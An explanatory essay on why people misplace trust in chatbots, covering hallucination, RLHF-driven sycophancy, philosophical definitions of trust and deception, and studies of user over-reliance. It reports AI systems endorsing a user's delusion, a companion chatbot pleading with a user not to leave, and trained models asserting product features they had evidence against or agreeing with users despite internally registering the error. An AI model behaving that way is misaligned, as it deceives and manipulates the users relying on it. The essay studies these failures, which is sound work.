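# Misplaced trust in generative AI: deception, autonomy, manipulation and responsibility for harm

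## What it means to misplace trust in a generative system

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in a large body of existing material. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which replies to questions in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about air fares, symptoms, court precedents and personal problems, and they act on the replies. They misplace their trust when it exceeds what the system's reliability or purpose warrants. Some of them are harmed, and philosophers, courts and legislators disagree about what went wrong and who should be held responsible.

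Four cases illustrate the range of misplaced trust. An airline's chatbot misstated a fare rule to a customer, who relied on the answer when buying tickets. A chatbot endorsed a user's delusion instead of questioning it. A lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented. A companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, pleaded with a user not to leave when they tried to say goodbye.

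### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers fit this function to an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that actually follow. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) explains that, after enough text, the model gives "paper" a higher probability than "shoe" near "pen". To answer a question, the program picks a likely next word with a little randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. After "The sun rises in the", it will usually pick "east", but it can also pick "west" or "morning".

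By itself, a language model does not look anything up. The philosopher Judith Simon, in the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, objects to treating chatbots as search engines because a search engine finds a text that somebody wrote, while a language model composes a new one. Many chatbots can now also search the web and work from the pages they find, which helps, but the model still composes the answer word by word.

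Hallucination is the usual name for a false statement that a model produces fluently and presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Bad training text is part of the reason models do this, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output is then at least about twice the sorter's rate of mistakes, less some corrections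 that are small when wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no sorter can do well on a birthday that is missing from the training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of birthdays that appear exactly once to estimate how many are missing. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage of training, called pretraining, should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

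Simon calls a correct answer from a generative system a matter of luck, which seems too strong, since large models seldom err on facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. The danger lies with obscure facts, which the models state just as fluently, so readers cannot tell from the wording whether an answer is reliable.

Developers then put the model through a second stage, post-training, to try to make it helpful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors at this stage to the tests, most of which award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, therefore has a better expected score than not answering. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1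 − *t*) points for a mistake. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering has a better expected score than not answering only if the answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, keeps both parts of this explanation.

Whether hallucination is inevitable affects what one can fairly demand of a developer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build by giving it a calculator and a list of questions with their answers, and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. That system avoids hallucination by declining nearly every question, so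 the two positions are closer than they look. The rate of hallucination therefore depends in part on how often a developer is willing to let its product decline.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models invented the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install by name. Invented names made up between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of all package mentions, depending on the model, compared with 3.59 per cent for the best model of 2024 in an earlier study. One of the five, GPT-5.4-mini, declined almost a third of the requests and still had the highest rate among the names it did give, so declining more often does not solve the problem if the model declines the wrong requests. Newer models have come out since, but a rate of about one in twenty-five is low enough that a user who checks the first ten names may well find nothing wrong and stop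 checking.

Sycophancy has a different origin. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm the user's stance even when doing so conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of post-training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. If the people comparing answers like to be told they are right, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot becomes more likely to agree with its users.

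*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on comparison data from the developer Anthropic. Evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training towards such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Human raters also often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on approval can increase hallucination too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. Sycophancy, like hallucination, is not a fixed property. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a modified training target that stays as close as possible to the usual one while keeping sycophancy from rising above its level before post-training.

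The lawyer's citations were hallucinations, and anyone who asked might have received something similar. Endorsing the delusion was sycophancy. That error was based on what the user already believed, which makes it much harder for that user to notice.

### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. Philosophers have mostly held that trust involves more than this. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) proposed that a person who trusts also depends on the other's good will towards them, and not merely on the other's habits, fears or interests. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily routine was so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Whether a failure would count as betrayal, rather than only as disappointment, became the standard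 test for whether someone had trusted.

Later writers doubted that trust depends on good will. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism alone, and Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. But on all these accounts, one can trust only something that can have a motive or take on an obligation, such as a person or perhaps a company.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this tradition to argue against an expert group of the European Commission, which had recommended that people should be able to trust AI systems themselves as well as the people behind them. Ryan accepts that a person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent, and be vulnerable to what it does. But trust also requires that the trusted party could betray us, which is possible only if it cares about us or can fairly be blamed for letting us down. An AI system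 feels nothing about the person who depends on it and cannot bear responsibility. The person can only predict its behavior from past performance, which Ryan calls reliance. Some theorists count such predictions as a form of trust. Ryan replies with the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

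Ryan therefore concludes that all trust in AI is misplaced, however accurate the system is. He also thinks the mistake does damage, because calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the people and organisations that built and deployed it. One can trust or distrust them in the full sense.

The obvious reply is that people go well beyond cautious reliance on chatbots and stop checking what they say. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, had already argued that this is a distinct form of trust, which people can have even towards objects. On his definition, to trust a source of information in some domain is to have an attitude of not questioning what it delivers there. This attitude combines a disposition to accept what the source delivers with a disposition to brush aside questions about whether one should. For example, a beginning climber relies on the rope while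 worrying about it, whereas an experienced climber trusts the rope and no longer thinks about whether it is reliable. Nguyen thinks we can even feel something like betrayal when such an object fails, as we do when our own memory fails, because we had made it part of how we think and act.

Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies the fallibility of memory and admits that her own is fallible, yet never doubts her memory of what she had for breakfast. On his account she still trusts her memory, because she does not question the particular things she remembers. A user may trust a chatbot in the same way, knowing that chatbots make mistakes, and saying so when asked, but still pasting an answer into a document without checking it.

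Ryan wrote before chatbots were in general use, and their conversational manner makes his advice harder to follow. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative systems can lead users to experience the output as if somebody had meant it, even when they do not believe that anybody did. His opening example is a woman in a café confiding in what seems to be an old friend but is a chatbot.

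None of this refutes Ryan, whose claim is about what a machine can deserve, while Nguyen's is about what people do. Nguyen offers his account as an addition to the older ones. Ryan would call trust in even a highly accurate system a mistake, whereas Nguyen could call it sensible, since nobody has time to question everything. Nguyen's notion seems more useful for explaining the harm in the airline and lawyer cases. The lawyer only had to stop checking what the chatbot told him, without supposing that it wished him well. Baier's notion fits companion chatbots better, because a user may well expect something like affection from one, and so does Ryan's complaint that the chatbot could not supply it.

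### When trust is misplaced, and who is involved

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trust can be unwarranted because it is badly grounded or because the conditions that would make it possible do not exist. Trust in a generative system can also be misplaced in two ways. A user can overrate the system's reliability and leave unchecked what needs checking, or mistake its purpose and expect care or loyalty from a product that its makers designed for something else. Users can make the first error without believing that the system has good will, so misplaced trust here includes excessive reliance.

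A model's reliability has to be judged task by task, because the same model may be dependable on Einstein's birthday and unreliable on a minor official's. Reliability can also change without notice. Nguyen warned that Google can alter how its search engine works while people go on trusting it as before, and the GPT-4o update was a change of this kind. The outcome of a single case does not settle whether trust was misplaced. A lawyer who files ten unchecked citations has trusted too much even if all ten happen to be genuine, while someone who consults a well-tested source and hits its one error in ten thousand has not obviously trusted too much. Misplaced trust is not necessarily the user's fault, since someone else may have encouraged it.

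Three parties may have contributed to that. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how it behaves by default, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system under its own name or for its own purposes, as the airline did with its chatbot. The user is the person who asks and then acts on the output, as the lawyer did with his brief. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training its models and offering them to the public as ChatGPT. People outside these roles can also be harmed, as the lawyer's client may be.

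Judging a case of misplaced trust raises several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. Was the output deceptive, in that it tended to give the user a false belief, and does it matter whether anyone intended that? Why did this user trust it? How did it affect the user's autonomy, meaning their capacity to form their own beliefs and make their own choices? Was the influence manipulative, meaning that it worked by some means other than giving good reasons? A companion chatbot's plea to stay, for example, may be manipulative without containing a false statement. Finally, who should answer for the harm, and in what way? A company or a person can owe an explanation or compensation without deserving blame.

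## Deciding whether an output was deceptive

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, and the airline's chatbot did that. Many philosophers find this definition too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that under this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would be deceiving people. Steffi would also be deceiving Paul when she truthfully tells him that there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday, because she means the philosopher David Lewis and Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis.

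### Deception as an intended false belief

On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, knowing or believing it to be false. Philosophers who accept this definition would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow that people can deceive by accident, so "deceive" has no settled meaning for a judge to look up.

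Deceiving also differs from lying. A liar states something he believes to be false, and he has lied even if nobody believes him. A deceiver has to make someone believe something false, but can do so by telling only truths, which philosophers call paltering. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it misleads John because she went on a date with Valentino last night.

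Two proposed amendments to the traditional definition matter for chatbots. The philosopher Thomas Carson argued that a deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he does not believe it is true. On his view, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and convinces a friend that it is, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous. The second amendment extends the definition to people who would have given up a false belief if the deceiver had not kept it going. Without it, the chatbot that endorsed a delusion could not have deceived its user, because the user already held the belief.

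All these versions still require an intention, and in the airline case nobody seems to have had one. Sometimes a human intention is easy to find. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, notes that the law can treat scammers who produce phishing emails with a language model as if they had written the emails themselves. But when a model hallucinates a slander about a real person, no human intended it. The traditional definition then applies only if the model itself has beliefs and intentions, which is controversial.

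### Indifference to the truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT bullshits, rather than lies or hallucinates. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). Frankfurt holds that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who praises the locals for making their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they did.

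Hicks, Humphries and Slater define hard bullshit as bullshit intended to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit as bullshit without that intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no attitudes, it has no concern for the truth. If it has something like intentions, these come from a design aimed at producing convincing text and don't include conveying the truth. They are less sure about hard bullshit, but suggest that ChatGPT's function of sounding like a normal conversation partner may amount to an intention to mislead.

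Fisher broadly agrees with the comparison but finds the argument hasty. Indifference may be a state of mind, which a mindless system cannot have. Even if lacking an attitude is enough, a bullshitter has to say something, and saying something normally takes an intention. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require mental states, under which a system bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with content it has not assessed for truth.

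By Fisher's definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT answered her prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond with a detailed story that included photographers. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident.

The original thesis does not distinguish answers that deceive people from answers that inform them. Bullshit can be true, so if everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit, then "the capital of France is Paris" is bullshit too. The thesis may be a reason not to take a chatbot's word, but Fisher's version is a little better for judging a single output, because one can at least investigate whether a given system checks its answers.

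### Whether models knowingly state falsehoods

Both the traditional definition and the bullshit thesis depend on what goes on inside a model, and researchers have begun to test this. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a marketplace in which a model advised shoppers. They gave the model private information that showed the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed it lacked the feature, or left the question open. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

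When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the model claimed that the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before that training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the information was inconclusive, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. These cases resemble the bridge example, because the model gave a confident assurance without any basis.

Liang and colleagues also measured indifference to truth. They used multiple-choice questions to find the probability *p* that the model assigns to a statement being true, and set *y* to 1 if the model asserts the statement to the shopper and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are nearly uncorrelated with its own estimates. An index near 0 means that the claims either consistently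 match the estimates or consistently contradict them, and Liang and colleagues call consistent contradiction lying.

Training raised the index by 0.285, so it cannot have been much above 0.7 beforehand. The researchers conclude that the model had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it. If they are right, indifference comes in degrees and results partly from training for approval. That would not fit well with the claim that every language model is indifferent by design. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that tracking the truth is not the same as caring about it. But then we could infer little about how often a model's output will be true from the fact that it is indifferent.

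A further question is whether such an estimate counts as a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, approached it through prediction. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains, including deciding whether patients need a test for kidney disease. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. They used some of the responses to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other responses.

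For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less consistent. A capable model thus behaves much as if it held one estimate and acted on it, which some philosophers think is all it takes to believe something. Smolin and Wilder also found that these estimates shift as a model reasons, so a judge would want to examine the specific conversation as well as the model in general. These findings are not evidence about whether a model intends to deceive anyone.

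The definition in *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits this evidence. It counts a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it to be false, whatever the statement's purpose. There are two ways to establish what the model believes. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the truth, such as the result of a search the model has just run. Alternatively, an evaluator can remove any pressure likely to produce a false answer, change as little else as possible, and see whether the model then gives the true answer.

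The shopping assistant had clear evidence whenever its information showed that the feature was missing. In the delusion case, one could ask the chatbot about the same idea without expressing the user's conviction. If the chatbot rejected it, its agreement with the user would look like a knowing falsehood.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for this inside twelve models that anyone can download. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model, largely the same heads register that a statement is false, whether the model is evaluating the statement on its own or responding to a user who believes it. Switching these heads off in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging statements only changed from 69 to 70 per cent. The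 signal evidently reduces agreement, so when the model agrees anyway, something else has outweighed it.

Pandey uses "lying" for a measurable signal and makes no claim about what the model knows or intends. The finding concerns plain factual errors, such as the wrong capital of Australia. Agreement on matters of opinion involves many of the same attention heads but a different signal. Many delusions fall between factual errors and opinions, since no training text could settle whether a user's neighbours are listening through the wall.

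A mismatch between a model's internal signals and its answer can also result from a bias towards one answer, even when it looks like concealment. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a very small model whose threshold for answering "yes" was far too low, so it said "yes" both to valid conclusions and to ones the researchers had sabotaged. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still tell the two kinds of conclusion apart almost perfectly. Four worked examples in the prompt corrected the threshold, and the model then answered about 82 per cent of the questions correctly.

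This work suggests that models sometimes represent the truth of what they deny. Sycophantic answers are the most likely to meet the belief condition of the traditional definition, but the definition also requires an intention to deceive. Liang and colleagues use "effective intent" to mean whatever outcome a system's behavior favors. In their experiment that outcome was a satisfied shopper, and the false belief was a means to it. A salesman who told the same falsehood to please a customer would have intended the false belief. We can say the same of a model only if it selected the falsehood as a means, and none of these experiments shows that it did.

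The lawyer's invented cases look different. A model that gives three different birthdays for the same man has no settled estimate for its answers to contradict, and invented citations probably arise in a similar way.

### Dropping the requirement of intent

Some writers think intention is irrelevant to whether an output was deceptive. The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for false impressions that arise in the ordinary use of a technology because its design plays on human habits of mind. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2025) applies the idea to ChatGPT. On this view, a system can deceive without having a goal or understanding its user. People generally assume information is true unless something seems suspicious, and they readily attribute human qualities to anything that converses. Designers can arrange the setting so that nothing raises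 suspicion.

Zhan and colleagues asked 220 users what kinds of deceptive output they had encountered. The most common were over-simplification (54 per cent) and outdated information (42 per cent). The researchers had supplied these categories, and the result shows how broadly the word "deceptive" can be applied, since few people would say that an old timetable had deceived them. The concept of banal deception seems more useful for explaining why people believe false outputs than for identifying which outputs are deceptive.

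On the Blog of the APA, Simon argues more fully that deception does not require intent, and distinguishes four kinds of deception. People can be wrong about who is answering, as when a client takes a chatbot for a human psychotherapist. They can be wrong about the system's capacities and mistake simulated empathy for real empathy. This happened in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple chatbot, even among users who knew it was a program. The content itself can mislead, as in deepfakes and scientific papers with fictitious references. Finally, when companies build generative AI into search engines or email programs, people can be wrong about its function and take a newly composed text for, say, an old email.

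Simon leaves intent out because a deception can do the same damage whether or not anyone intended it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone did. Requiring intent also makes it harder to hold developers responsible. She wants deception to work like disparate impact in discrimination law, where it is enough that a practice affects groups differently. The doctrine of disparate treatment, by contrast, requires an intention to discriminate. That intention is notoriously difficult to prove in court, and a worker whom a hiring rule shuts out is no better off if the employer meant no harm.

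Simon accepts that her definition of deception blurs the line between deceiving someone and making an honest mistake. She calls the definition a conceptual choice and defends it on ethical grounds. Power demands responsibility, she argues, so technology companies should answer for the harm they cause through negligence as well as through ill intent.

This is a good argument for holding companies to account, but it does not quite show that their errors are deceptions. We can hold a company responsible for a negligent mistake without calling the mistake a deception. Discrimination law has separate names for its two doctrines, and someone judging chatbot cases could likewise distinguish intended deception from deceptive effect. Simon accepts that intent affects how much blame somebody deserves.

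Owain Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", a standard that supplies some of the missing boundary. Tarsney's paper quotes their definition, which covers statements that contemporary systems should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false. The standard doesn't require intent, but it excuses errors that no current system could have avoided. It also becomes more demanding as systems improve. An invented court case is harder to excuse in a chatbot that can search legal databases than in one that cannot look anything up. Evidence like Pandey's would help apply the standard, because a model that registered an error could presumably have recognized it.

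This standard has a serious gap because it does not cover paltering, which involves no falsehood. In the marketplace experiment, Liang and colleagues found that paltering did nearly twice as much damage to shoppers' decisions after the training as before, and more than any other misleading technique they measured. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Tarsney replies that people usually cannot question an advertisement or a political message, and that an unwary user will not think to ask. A capable system might also discourage such questions, or answer them misleadingly without saying anything false.

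### Tarsney's semi-ideal test

Tarsney sets three requirements for a better definition. It should cover misleading truths as well as falsehoods. It should not depend on attributing mental states to an AI system, or on finding a human whose mental states can stand in for them. And it should judge the effect on a person against what she would think on reflection, not against what somebody else considers true or rational. He adds the last requirement to avoid paternalism. A system designed to make people believe what the evidence supports might conceal real side effects of vaccines if people were likely to overreact to them.

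Tarsney's definition of deception relies on what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question if she has seen all the publicly available information that bears on it and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. He does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusion. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse under these conditions. He defines manipulation in the same way, with choices in place of beliefs.

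Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a supplement works, and would settle on 70 per cent after reading all the studies. An answer that lowers her estimate to 40 per cent is deceptive. An answer that raises it to 95 per cent is also deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true, because it leaves her 25 points from her considered view when she started only 20 points away.

Such a strict standard would classify much normal human speech as deceptive. Tarsney gives the example of a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award it won but doesn't mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organization. He thinks AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. We can tolerate mild deception from one another because we expect it and adjust for it, and because people are roughly equal in their ability to persuade.

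Neither protection is secure against AI. A single system can write personalized messages to millions of people or simulate a crowd on social media. Future systems may persuade people very effectively without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to rely on them without thinking. Tarsney relies on his navigation app this way, and it could easily send him past particular billboards. Evans and colleagues add that strict rules may be cheaper to enforce on machines, and that a machine's right to lie matters less than a person's.

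Read literally, the test can classify a truthful disclosure of private information as deception. If a shop's chatbot reveals a defect that nobody has published, it moves the customer's beliefs away from what she would have concluded from public sources. Tarsney could fix this by counting what the speaker knows as available information.

Tarsney's refusal to assume that people reason well creates a harder problem. Someone with a firm delusion might see all the evidence, think about it for weeks, and still endorse the delusion. By Tarsney's standard, a chatbot that encouraged the delusion would not have deceived that person. Tarsney could answer that the alternative is to let developers or regulators decide what people ought to believe, but the result is still uncomfortable because this user is among those who most need protection.

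### Verdicts on the four cases

Applied to the four cases, the five definitions give these results:

| Definition | Misstated fare rule | Endorsed delusion | Invented court cases | Companion's plea to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: an intended false belief | No, since nobody seems to have intended it | Unproven: the model may have represented the truth, but intention is a separate matter | No, since nobody seems to have intended it | Only if the company meant users to believe that the program has feelings |
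| Hicks, Humphries and Slater: bullshit | Bullshit, as a correct answer would be | Bullshit | Bullshit | Doubtful, since a plea is neither true nor false |
| Natale: banal deception | Yes: an official website discourages doubt | Yes: agreement in conversation feels like a second opinion | Yes: the citations look like real ones | Yes: the program's manner suggests a person |
| Simon: deception without intent | Yes, about content and function | Yes, about content and probably capacities | Yes, about content and function | Yes, about capacities, if the user takes the distress to be real |
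| Tarsney: movement away from considered beliefs | Yes: the real rule would have corrected the belief | Depends on whether the belief would have survived evidence and time | Yes: court records would have exposed them | Yes, if it leaves the user with a belief about the program that they would reject on reflection |

For the fare rule and the court cases, the disagreement is almost entirely about intent. Everyone can accept that a chatbot's output gave the customer and the lawyer false beliefs. It seems best to call those outputs deceptive in effect, and to consider intent and negligence only when deciding who deserves blame. The lawyer then included the false citations in a brief, and whether he deceived the court in the traditional sense depends on what he knew when he filed it.

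Even people who agree that deception doesn't require intent can disagree about the delusion case. Simon can call the chatbot's endorsement deceptive because it supported a false belief, while Tarsney has to know how this particular user would have responded to evidence. The test for knowing falsehoods seems more practical here because it only requires someone to put the same idea to the chatbot without the user's conviction, and the result does not depend on how well a deluded person reasons.

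The companion's plea contains no explicit claim, so any deception lies in the implication that there is somebody there to hurt. A user who believes this has a false belief about the program's capacities. But another user may know that the companion is software, form no false belief, and still find it hard to leave.

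## Finding out why the user trusted the output

A false statement about a fare rule does no harm to a customer who ignores it, but the airline's customer believed it and bought tickets. Anyone judging the case needs to know whether that trust was a mistake and, if so, what led to it.

### Misplaced trust and bad luck

Many researchers call reliance on an AI system appropriate when people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this standard "outcome-graded" and argues against it, because a sensible decision can have an unlucky result. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, and an AI system predicts that both will repay. If only one does, the outcome-graded standard implies that the bank should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other, though it had no way to know which applicant would repay.

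The proposed alternative is strategy-graded reliance, under which relying on a system is appropriate if the person could expect it to do better than they would. That expectation can vary from case to case. For example, experienced photographers leave automatic exposure on for most pictures but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong.

Chatbot users usually have a third option, which is to check the answer. The lawyer may well have been worse than the chatbot at recalling precedents, in which case he was right to prefer its recall to his own. His trust was still misplaced, because a false citation in a brief is a serious matter and he could have looked up each case in a few minutes. The airline's customer has a better claim to have been unlucky, since the answer came from the airline, which is where most people would have gone to check it.

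### The calibration gap and the overreliance rate

The calibration gap is a user's average confidence in a system's answers minus the share of those answers that are right. The overreliance rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that the user accepts.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its user is on average 95 per cent confident in its answers, so her calibration gap is 95 − 80 = 15 percentage points. She accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, which gives an overreliance rate of 70 per cent. She also rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so her underreliance rate is 5 per cent.

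Another user might be exactly 80 per cent confident in every answer and act on all of them. His calibration gap is zero, but his overreliance rate is 100 per cent because he cannot tell which 20 answers are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by relying on a system too much or too little overall from the loss caused by relying on it in the wrong instances.

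Real users seem to have particular trouble judging which AI advice to follow. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was wrong a quarter of the time, and participants followed about 61 per cent of the wrong advice. Presenting the advice differently changed how much of it they followed, but not how well they told good advice from bad. With one version of the interface, they followed 67.8 per cent of the right advice and 56.2 per cent of the wrong advice. With another, the figures were 77.4 and 64.6 per cent.

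These measures need many answers from the same user, but a court usually has one answer and one user. It therefore helps to know what generally makes people trust an answer they should have doubted.

### Fluent wording and long explanations

Readers cannot see how confident a model is, so they go by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works. They showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

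To compare the two, take one right answer and one wrong answer at random and see which has the higher confidence. Guessing would pick the right answer 50 per cent of the time. The models' own confidence picked it 75 to 78 per cent of the time, but the participants' confidence only managed about 59 to 60 per cent when they read the models' normal explanations. The models carried information about their own likely errors that their wording failed to pass on. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for this kind of mismatch between human confidence and model confidence, whereas the definition above compares human confidence with accuracy.)

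In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much confidence they expressed. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Long explanations made participants more confident than short ones, but did not help them spot errors. Participants' confidence identified the right answer 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with a bare answer and a statement of confidence.

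The researchers chose questions across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People used to better performance would overestimate them, which may account for some of the measured overconfidence. It would not explain why length increased people's confidence. The models are old by now, but it is the readers who tend to take length as a sign of quality.

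### Human-like conversation

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, had a few exchanges with it and then asked him to leave the room. ELIZA had no information to offer, so she cannot have been responding to its accuracy.

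Klenk uses the term "experience-as-real" for the effect in which output feels as if somebody meant it. He classes the effect as an affordance, a psychologists' term for an action that an object makes natural, as a chair makes sitting natural. A conversational interface, an apparent memory and a voice all strengthen the effect.

*The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026) describes a Confucian view that people reveal good will through consistent conduct, since nobody can inspect another's intentions. A chatbot that always listens patiently would seem to show good will in this way. This helps explain why users of a companion chatbot might expect the good will that Baier considered essential to trust, but it is less helpful for explaining why a user believes what a chatbot says about a fare rule.

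Klenk and Islam argue from concepts and examples, while *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. A conversation with a language model persuaded people much more often than a single line stating the model's answer did.

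However, participants trusted language models 83 per cent of the time and human advisers only 65 per cent. If chatbots earned trust just by resembling people, actual people should have done at least as well. The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, so the models may have argued better. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, so one question in the delusion case is whether the user would have trusted the chatbot if it had disagreed with them.

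### Trust borrowed from tools, citations and advertising

Some trust comes from outside the conversation. Someone who has used a search engine for years has good reason to trust it, but that reason may not apply to an answer that a language model writes on the same page. The airline's customer had good reason to think that an airline knows its own fares.

Citations can lend authority too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians also judged whether the sources that the model cited supported its answer, and this made a large difference to what they did:

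| Situation | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps their own answer | 92% | 35% |

A supporting source therefore made physicians more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some of the difference may reflect how convincing they already found the answer. Even so, trained professionals abandoned correct answers because a wrong one came with a reference, which makes the lawyer's mistake seem less unusual.

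Companies also encourage trust directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that OpenAI often highlights accuracy when announcing new models, and that Google did the same for Gemini 2.5. It warns of an "accuracy paradox", in which greater accuracy gives users a false sense of certainty and makes them trust the output blindly.

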